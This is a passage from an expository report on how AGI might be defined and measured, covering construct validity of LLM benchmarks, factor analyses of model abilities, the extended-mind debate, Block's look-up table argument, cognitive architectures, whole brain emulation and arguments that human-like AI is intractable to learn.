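A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes two checks that psychologists use: scores should correlate with scores on similar tests, and should not correlate with scores on tests of something else. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies these checks to mathematics benchmarks. Models' scores on two such benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more closely than with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise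 the benchmarks may measure only how good a model is at benchmarks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example of a test with poor validity. A neural network very accurately sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, but it relied partly on the presence of rulers, which were more common in photographs of malignant lesions.

Comparing people with machines also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in both groups. In the notation of *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the condition is:

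F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Once you know someone's true level of an ability, knowing their group should not change the scores you expect from them on a test of it. A mathematics exam in English breaks this condition when it is used to compare native speakers with recent immigrants. An immigrant who is equally good at mathematics will tend to score lower, so the gap between the groups partly reflects their English.

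Personality questionnaires have failed checks of invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that psychologists find in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some suggested the opposite behaviour. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at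 all.

These results are weaker evidence against tests of ability. A model can describe itself as calm whether or not it behaves calmly, but an ability test requires it to do the task, such as solving an integral. However, as The Yale Review points out, tests for people were designed on the assumption that nobody has memorised much of the internet.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis, the method used to map human abilities, to language models, treating each model as a person who has taken a set of tests. Finding the same abilities in models as in people would be a reason to use the same map for both.

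The first such study was Burnell and Hao's *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024 with a much larger sample. Three more analyses came out in 2026, including Kearns's thesis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In the table, a factor's share of the variance is the proportion of the variation in scores that it accounts for.

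| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and Hao | 29 | 27 | Three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and a smaller one for literacy and specialist knowledge |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |
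| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor with 90% of the variance, or 77% after allowing for release dates |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | A dominant factor that appears to stand in for model size |

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis.

The general factor resembles g in people but accounts for more of the variance than the 40–60% that g typically does. The broad abilities below it do not match the human ones. Ilić and Gignac specified factors in advance from CHC theory, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit, according to Kearns. Burnell and Hao's three factors came from a small sample, and their fit also fell short of the usual standard.

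Krakauer's results suggest a different grouping of abilities from the one in CHC theory. After he allowed for release dates, the closest pairs of tests were school arithmetic with coding, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science. CHC theory would put the two mathematics tests together.

These studies can't show whether the full structure of human abilities applies to machines, because they relied mostly on text-based tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For example, if every model scored zero for lasting memory, memory could not have appeared as a factor.

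A general factor is also harder to interpret in models than in people. Developers train models on much of the same text, and later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer adjusted for release date by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its date, which reduced the 90% to 77%. Size can also make scores rise together. If bigger models do better at both French and chess, scores on the two will be correlated even if separate parts of the network handle them. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with size, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them.

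Kearns found that a statistical model fitted the data better when it included the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and that the dominant factor was then unnecessary. But the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Networks of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, so size is only a rough measure of what developers put in.

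Krakauer also claims that removing the general factor reveals trade-offs, such as between knowledge and coding. When he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs, because his calculation would produce about the same average without them. All five tests contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. Those five differences must add up to about zero, so their average correlation must be close to −0.25.

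Even if models' scores share a general factor, their abilities can be uneven compared with people's. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on mazes and 80, 90 and 100 on grammar, and people average 85 on both. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model is far below the human average on mazes. A model's rank among other models on one task can therefore predict its rank on another, without showing how close it is to human level on either.

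### Long contexts, search and the whole-system rule

A jagged profile matters less if a system can use its strengths to cover its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such "capability contortions", such as using a long context in place of lasting memory or search in place of recall. They warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They suggest a better kind of memory, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

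Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that the human brain also has specialised modules, and that testing a model without its usual components would not show how it performs in use.

The same system can fail a memory test under the AGI Score and pass it under DeepMind's rule. Suppose an assistant has fixed weights and a notes file that it reads before each conversation and updates afterward. Testers teach it 100 facts over three weeks, and it later recalls 95, while people without notes recall 40 on average. If a grader treats the file as a contortion, meaning a workaround for a missing ability, the assistant gets zero for memory storage and its AGI Score cannot exceed 90%. It ranks well above the median person for memory under DeepMind's rule.

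Under both approaches, researchers still have to decide what counts as part of the system. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' objections to long contexts is that they take a lot of computation, but that doesn't determine whether a long context is memory. Writing out a chain of reasoning is also a workaround, since it uses fluency in text to make up for weak reasoning. Yet they tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which can reason at length before answering, and gave it credit for the results.

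Burnell and colleagues want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools as the machine. If the assistant's notes file is a tool, people should get notebooks, and they might recall 95 facts too. If the file is a built-in module, people should not get notebooks. The assistant could therefore be far above the median or level with it, depending on how the testers classify the file.

Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down. He argues that writing, mathematics and institutions account for much of what is distinctive about human thought. But examiners often have a good reason to ban notes, because they want to find out what a doctor or a pilot can do when there is no time to look things up. It is best to test a machine with the tools it will have when it is in use. These include whatever preserves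 a model's reasoning from one move to the next, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked the same question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He also hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes.

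Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was stored where she could use it. Otto's notebook entry plays the same role as Inga's memory. It was there before he looked, and together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains why he walked to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside. They conclude that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and that the notebook is part of his memory.

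Clark and Chalmers counted only some of the things a person can look up as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote the entries because he had accepted them. They thought the internet would usually fail these conditions, though certain files on someone's own computer might meet them.

These conditions give different results for the two contortions. The assistant's notes file meets them if it is always available and the assistant wrote the notes and relies on them. A web search does not, because strangers wrote the pages and a careful system should check them. A long context could meet them during a conversation, but it is not lasting memory unless the software saves and reloads it.

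The main objection, from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can be connected to a mind and help it without being part of it. Robert Rupert adds that notebooks don't work like human memory. For example, when people learn new things, it can interfere with remembering old ones, but a new entry in a notebook leaves the earlier pages intact. Clark replies that a creature with a differently built memory could still remember.

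An ability-map definition need not require interference, which is a drawback of human memory. A more important difference is that people often use what they remember without looking for it. Suppose the assistant's file records that a client has moved from York to Leeds. The assistant gives the new address when asked but, unlike a person who remembered the move, books a train to York for the next meeting.

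Tests can detect this difference. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' memory items requires a system to apply a user's preferences consistently over time without being reminded. If a system with a notes file passes many such tests, only someone who defines memory by its mechanism can deny that the system remembers.

### Whether the faculties are separate even in people

Both approaches assume that memory is a distinct ability that a system can have or lack. Philosophers and psychologists debate which mental categories correspond to real divisions in the mind, a question they call "cognitive ontology." If a category is only a convenient way to describe people, there is less reason to expect it to fit machines.

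Factor analysis can't settle this, because different theories can explain the same correlations. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from g as a single capacity that causes the pattern, which is disputed. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson long ago proposed a rival explanation, that every test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them.

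Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 processes on average, and the correlation between their scores will be about 36/60 = 0.6. All the tests will appear to share a general ability, although none of the 100 processes is general. A broad ability such as fluid reasoning could also be the result of this kind of overlap.

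Some of the listed faculties may also overlap. If reasoning is little more than working memory, the AGI Score counts nearly the same ability twice. Memory and imagination seem to overlap as well. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and his colleagues reported that patients whose amnesia came from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, were much worse than healthy people at imagining new experiences.

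Other divisions have better support. Burnell and colleagues note that people can learn a skill without learning facts, as when patients improve at a task without remembering that they practised it. But they say that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled, and that their list is a practical framework rather than the definitive account.

The grouping of tests, like the choice of scoring rule, can't change whether a system counts as AGI if the standard is a perfect score. But it does affect partial scores such as GPT-5's, which was lower because Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory in two. It also matters to developers deciding what to fix, since a low score for "reasoning" can mislead them if the real problem is memory.

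### A list drawn from one species

Critics also object that a list of human abilities is anthropocentric because it treats human intelligence as the only kind. Krakauer would rather describe intelligence along many dimensions, so that people, animals and machines could each be strong in different ones. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers and taking in text without seeing or hearing it. Neither ability would make up for a weakness elsewhere on their list.

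Many task-based definitions also refer to people. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all define AGI by comparison with humans, whereas Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided this. But a task-based definition may use people only to set the pass mark, while a definition based on the functions of the human mind also uses them to decide what to test. The second kind is therefore more open to the objection that tests of human abilities may not mean the same for machines.

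The usual reply is that researchers have to start somewhere, and humans are, in Hendrycks and colleagues' words, "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is a good reason to begin with human abilities, but researchers can't tell from one example which of its features are essential. Someone who had seen only stone arch bridges could list the features that every good one has. A bridge with all of these features would probably hold, but a steel suspension bridge would hold just as well despite lacking some of them.

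Passing every test of human ability would be strong evidence of general intelligence, while failing one would be weaker evidence against it. A critic of the failing system should be able to name something useful that it can't do as a result. This is easy if the system can't retain anything new, since it couldn't run a month-long project, but harder if it can't judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

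Testers can also test a human ability without requiring machines to exercise it as humans do. For example, Burnell and colleagues say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page, but they let the machine receive the text directly.

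## AGI defined by how the human mind works

A mechanism definition requires a machine to work as the human mind does in the respects that matter, though supporters of this approach disagree about which respects those are. An ability-map definition requires only that the machine perform as well as a person, so a machine that understands a text as well as a person does can do so by any method.

### The same answers and the same procedure

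The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), distinguished two ways a program can match a person. The program is weakly equivalent if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also reaches those outputs by the same procedure, which for Pylyshyn means the same steps built from the same basic operations.

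Suppose Ana and Ben both multiply 37 by 48. Ana uses long multiplication, adding 37 × 8 = 296 and 37 × 40 = 1,480 to get 1,776. Ben starts at zero and adds 37 forty-eight times. Their methods give the same answer to every problem, so they are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent because they use different steps.

Someone who saw only their answers could still tell them apart by their timing and mistakes. If the problem changes to 37 × 12, Ben has a quarter as many steps, while Ana still needs four single-digit products. If Ben loses count and stops one step early, he gets 1,739, which is 37 too low. If Ana forgets to carry the 5 from 7 × 8 = 56, she gets 1,726, which is 50 too low. Psychologists use this kind of evidence to work out how people think. With machines, the pattern matters more than the speed, because a computer may be faster than a person at every problem and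 still slow down on the same ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a programmer could add pauses and mistakes to imitate Ana.

Researchers can also look inside a machine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That description did not match the procedure they had traced, so a system's own explanation is poor evidence of strong equivalence.

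A sensible definition of AGI based on how the human mind works has to specify some broader feature of human thinking rather than a match in every procedure, because two people who multiply in different ways can both be intelligent. Anyone proposing such a definition also has to explain why a machine without that feature would not be an AGI.

### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that internal processes matter to whether a system is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, people often present his argument as a conclusive objection to the test.

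He begins by improving the view he wants to refute. Passing a Turing test is a poor definition of intelligence because it depends on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still qualify. His argument then runs as follows:

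1. If behaviour is enough for intelligence, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible reply, so it has the capacity.
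4. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches strings of letters, and its programmers thought of everything clever that it types. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".

Whether a system is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Eyes and ears can distinguish only a finite number of inputs, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of sights and sounds that a robot might encounter in a given period, along with a suitable response to each.

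People who reject the argument usually reject step 4 or deny that the machine in step 3 is relevant. Someone who rejects step 4 might say that anything that talks sensibly about every subject is intelligent by definition, and that Block is changing the meaning of the word. Block replies with an example. Jones plays chess brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. Most people would stop calling Jones a genius once they found out, so the ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead.

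Block also denies that his view is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychologists find that they process information quite differently from us. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. His argument excludes only one kind of process, looking up replies that someone else thought of. It therefore gives much less support to a mechanism definition than people often assume, because a definition that required human processes would exclude the Martians, whom Block considers intelligent.

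### Nobody could build the table

The usual reply is that the table is far too big to exist. Block discusses an estimate that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A smaller version of the machine stores each shared opening only once and has one reply for each remark. It would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, because the interrogator makes only half the remarks. Even this version would fail by the interrogator's sixth remark, when the number of possible openings rises from 10⁷⁵ to 10⁹⁰, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

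Block answers that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. He adds that because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, a smaller machine that combines a limited set of stored conversations with Weizenbaum's tricks might converse as well as most people.

His main answer works against a philosopher who claims that "intelligent" simply means "behaves intelligently". It is weaker against people who define AGI by tasks. They want a standard for machines that someone might build, so what matters to them is whether a feasible machine could pass a hard test by looking up the answers. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that passing a Turing test could be statistical evidence of intelligence, though not logical proof. If a machine has far less storage than a table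 of answers would need, and the tester chooses questions unpredictably, a long run of sensible replies shows that the machine has a more compact way of producing them.

A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, too few to store even a tiny fraction of the table. It also learns from a finite amount of text, so it can't have seen a reply to every possible question. But a model can memorise a few thousand test questions and their answers, which makes it a small version of Block's machine for that test, so its behaviour is good evidence of something more than look-up only if the questions are new.

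Some AI researchers would build the limit into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Someone could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block says this definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on internal processing. It may also exclude people if it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, because human thinking may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a cut-down version of Block's machine might pass.

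The concession is small, though, because an observer can measure how much memory, power and time a machine uses without knowing what procedure it follows. Majumdar's task-based formula already includes a limit on these resources, and a strict limit would exclude the table.

Another objection is that the machine works only because the programmers know how long the conversation will last. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could converse for 500 years. A table that covered a human lifetime would therefore match a human's capacity.

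### Cognitive architectures

A mechanism definition has to specify what an AGI's processes should be like, as well as rule out look-up tables. The most detailed proposals come from research on cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is the structure of a mind that stays fixed while its knowledge changes. It includes the mind's memory systems, how they exchange information and how the mind chooses its next step. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell urged psychologists to look for a single set of mechanisms that explained all their experiments, instead of producing a separate theory for each one.

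Newell worked with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom on an architecture called Soar. Soar's rules propose possible next steps, and the program picks one at a time. If the rules don't determine which to pick, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, works on it and saves the result as a new rule, so it won't get stuck at the same point again.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, makes detailed predictions about timing. To multiply 7 by 8, an ACT-R model first holds the problem in a small store called a buffer. A rule that fits the problem requests the fact from long-term memory, which returns 56, and another rule writes down the 6 and carries the 5. Each rule takes about 50 milliseconds. The time needed to retrieve the fact depends on how often and how recently the model has used it:

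retrieval time = F × e^(−A)

ACT-R predicts that a person takes Fe^(−A) seconds to recall a fact, where A is the fact's activation, which rises with use, and F is a constant that researchers fit to the data. If F is one second, a well-practised fact with an activation of 1.5 takes 0.22 seconds to recall, and a less familiar one with an activation of 0.5 takes 0.61 seconds. Researchers can compare these predictions with how long people take, so ACT-R aims at strong equivalence, which means matching the mind's processes as well as its outputs.

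In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere set out what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, had in common. Their summary, now called the Common Model of Cognition, has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and events, and a long-term memory for skills. Working memory connects the others. The skill memory selects one action per cycle of about 50 milliseconds, and learning updates both long-term memories as the system runs.

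There is some evidence that the brain is organised as the Common Model describes. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) matched each part of the model to a region of the brain and analysed scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. The Common Model was much better than six rival architectures at predicting how activity in one region affected activity in another. However, this shows only that it was the best of seven simple architectures, each of which treated large areas of the brain as single units.

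If AGI meant a system with this organisation, the forgetful office system would not qualify, because neither of its long-term memories learns as it works. Its developers could bring it closer by adding a notes file that it updated and a loop that chose one action at a time. Researchers already design software around language models in this way. CoALA, for example, gives a language model separate memories, a fixed set of possible actions and a cycle for deciding between them. The resemblance might still be superficial, because in the Common Model, practice gradually changes a person's skills, whereas the office system's notes would leave its underlying model unchanged.

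Being organised like the human mind isn't enough to make a system an AGI. Soar and ACT-R have had most of that organisation for decades, and nobody thinks either is an AGI. A definition based on architecture therefore also needs a condition about what the system can do. Anderson and Lebiere combined both kinds of condition in their 2003 "Newell test", a list of 12 criteria that Newell had proposed for a theory of the mind. Some concern behaviour, such as using language and responding in real time, while others concern how the theory relates to human development, evolution and the brain.

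### Lists of required components

Other researchers identify abilities that make up human thought without saying exactly how they fit together. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that machines should have an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, as young children do. The paper also proposes that machines should learn by building models of what causes what, combine old concepts into new ones, and get better at learning with practice.

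Their evidence was that the neural networks of the time needed far more experience than people. One well-known system had trained on each of 49 Atari video games for about 924 hours, while the professional player in the comparison had practised for about two hours. That evidence is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people did on nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3. Astra may have acquired the ingredients on the list during training, or it may have managed without some of them. Its score can't show which, so someone who defined AGI by these ingredients would have to examine the model's internal workings.

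Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would happen after each possible action. A cost module rates how bad each outcome would be, an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for each task. Someone planning to carry a full cup across a room would use the world model to foresee a spill and the cost module to reject the route that led to it.

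Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, go further and make components part of a definition. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way that people do. Their definition concerns the second. A truly intelligent system would have five main components:

- embodied sensory fusion, which combines the senses in one shared representation
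- core directives, the basic aims that guide the system
- dynamic schemata, frameworks of knowledge that change with experience
- a network of closely connected specialist modules
- an orchestration layer, which controls what gets the system's full attention

The definition also includes a sixth component, interconnectedness, which is supposed to emerge from the other five but has no independent measure. A five-level scale grades systems by the five measurable components. Consciousness isn't required, because nobody can measure it directly.

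The orchestration layer shows how such a definition can judge a system by its internal structure. It is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the mind has many specialist processes running in parallel and a small workspace that broadcasts its contents to all of them. Many leading language models also contain specialist sub-networks, with a router that selects a few of them for each word or part of a word. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that these models still fall short because they have no limited workspace that broadcasts its contents back to separate modules. A critic could ask why a machine should need a small workspace, since the limit might help any mind set priorities or might be a restriction that only brains have.

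They also give a mathematical sketch of how schemas change. When something new happens, the system estimates the probability that it belongs to each existing schema. If a probability is above a high threshold, the system slightly adjusts that schema. If all of them are below a low threshold, it creates a new schema. These rules can prevent the system from ever creating a new schema. If the existing schemas are the only options, their probabilities must add up to 1, so a system with four schemas always gives at least one of them a probability of 25% or more. If the low threshold were 20%, the system could never create a fifth schema, however strange the event was. Adding a "none of these" option would solve the problem.

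The evidence that current systems lack human-like intelligence has also weakened. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite the low single-digit scores of leading models on ARC-AGI-2, but the best models have since scored almost perfectly. They also cite Krakauer's finding that the share of variance in models' test scores explained by a general factor fell from as much as 92% to about 64%, and conclude that scaling has made models more specialised. But that factor only describes how models differ from one another, so it would shrink if some companies concentrated on coding and others on science, even if every model became broader.

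They call their definition a stipulation, report no working system, and leave open whether a system at the top level would be truly intelligent. Their list is therefore more useful as a research programme than as a test of whether AGI has arrived.

### Whole brain emulation

The strictest way to match the human mind would be to copy a particular brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out how this might work in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Engineers would scan a brain in microscopic detail, use software to turn the images into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. If the model captured everything relevant, it would behave essentially like the original brain, even if nobody understood how.

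The main uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail a simulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if a model of neurons sending pulses to each other was enough. That is roughly what the largest supercomputers can do today. Their estimate rises to 10²² if the model had to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell, and to 10²⁵ if it also had to include the cell's chemistry.

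Scanning is a long way behind. Researchers have completed maps of small nervous systems and of small pieces of larger ones:

| What researchers mapped | Neurons | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 3,016 | 2023 |
| Adult female fruit fly, whole brain | 139,255 | 2024 |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 84,000 | 2025 |
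| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | more than 166,000 | 2025 |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the female fly's brain. A map of connections is also not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for four decades but still can't reproduce everything the worm does, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the worm's body alter it. Wiring can still reveal a lot. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation of the fly's brain from its connections and the type of signal each neuron sends. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding.

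An emulation would meet a mechanism definition even if nobody knew which features of the mind matter, because it would copy them all. Yet it might fail the other definitions. An emulation of a typical adult would be below the human median on at least one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, and would lose points on the AGI Score for any calculus it had forgotten. It also wouldn't outperform most experts at most jobs. Anyone who thinks such a system clearly has general intelligence has a reason to think those thresholds are too high.

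Not everyone would accept that an emulation was intelligent. Block lists simulations of a person's particles or neurons among devices that behave sensibly but are arguably not intelligent. He says a computer calculating the paths of the particles in a philosopher's body would be mimicking philosophy rather than doing it. A functionalist of Putnam's kind would disagree if the simulated neurons affected each other as the real ones did, because the simulation would then have the same pattern of causes and effects.

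### A definition, a route or a kind of evidence

People who want AI to resemble the mind may be making any of three claims. The first is that AGI means a system that works like the mind. The second is that copying the mind is the best way to build AGI, however AGI is defined. The third is that similarity to the mind is the best evidence that a system is an AGI. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

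Lake and colleagues and LeCun mainly argue that human or animal minds show the best way to build machines that learn faster and plan better. If a company built such machines another way, the researchers' advice would prove unnecessary, but the machines would be just as useful.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu defend their definition by arguing that definitions based on performance give engineers no guidance about what to build. This argument concerns how to build AGI rather than what AGI is, and the same objection applies to many good definitions. For example, a vaccine can be defined as something that trains the body to resist a disease. Doctors can use this definition to check whether they have made a vaccine, even though it doesn't include instructions for making one. If the definition also required a specific method, it would exclude vaccines made in any other way.

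Their other main argument is that a test score depends on both a system's ability and what was in its training data, and an outsider can't separate the two. Looking inside the system could help, for instance by showing whether it worked out an answer or recalled it. Chollet's solution to the same problem is to test the system on new tasks. The two methods work well together, and neither requires AGI to be human-like. Someone who only cares whether a system can run an office could still inspect its memory to predict how it will handle a project longer than any test.

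Partial resemblance to the human mind is weaker evidence. A system with a module labelled "working memory" may use it quite differently from a person, just as Claude said it carried the one when it had added the numbers another way. To make a persuasive case, researchers would have to show that the module does a similar job to human working memory, for example by disabling it and checking whether the system then makes the mistakes people make when their working memory is overloaded.

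### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn from data?

Some cognitive scientists think that no one will build a human-like system by training it on human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that the task is intractable, meaning that as situations become more complex, the time or data needed grows so fast that no realistic computer could complete it.

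They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples as desired of situations and what people do in them, with no errors in the data, and can use any method of learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that acts in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

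Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds about 0.4% of the time. The program must beat that rate by the margin ε(n), which can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

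The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets examples of yes-or-no answers and must decide whether some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that no efficient method can do this, on the standard but unproven assumption that a large class of hard problems has no efficient solution.

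Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient way to learn human-like behaviour. A solver could apply it to the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance several times, keep the best program it produced and test that program on new examples. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

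Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are only "decoys" of human thought, and that claims that AGI will inevitably arrive soon are false. They add that building language, reasoning and perception separately would not solve the problem. If engineers could efficiently build the parts and put them together, they would have an efficient way to build the whole, which the proof rules out. They also reject what they call "makeism", the idea that building a mind is enough to explain it. They still think psychologists should use ideas from computer science to develop and test theories.

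The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. It works only if the learning method has to succeed on every set of examples that Perfect-vs-Chance might involve, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that this problem has "no special connection to human cognition". Some of those sets are too hard for any efficient method to learn. For example, a short program could answer yes or no to each question by encrypting it with a hidden key, and its answers would look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour is far more regular, in that someone who accepts a cup of coffee on Monday, for instance, will probably accept one on Tuesday.

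Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would show that machines can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The proof looks the same with photographs in place of situations and labels in place of behaviours. Yet neural networks label these photographs far more accurately than chance, so the argument must either contain an error or not apply to real data.

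To repair the proof, its supporters would first have to define "human-like" precisely enough to separate human behaviour from secret codes, and then show that human-like behaviour is still hard to learn. They would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. A network for recognising images, for example, may be designed to process a cat in much the same way wherever it appears in a photograph. Such biases help with some data and hurt with others, so a result about learning in general doesn't show how well a particular system will learn from human data. Restricting the proof to a subset of the data leads to a similar difficulty, because its supporters would have to define the subset. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, has since translated arguments for doubting language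 models into the terms of the theory of computation, to separate formal proofs from conjecture and intuition.

Even a repaired proof would only describe what happens as situations become longer and longer. It wouldn't show at what length learning becomes impractical, and that length might be beyond anything an office assistant has to deal with. It also wouldn't rule out AGI defined by task performance, since a system could do accounts better than an accountant without behaving like an accountant in other situations. And it wouldn't apply to whole brain emulation, because the engineers would have a scan of the brain to work from as well as examples of what people do.

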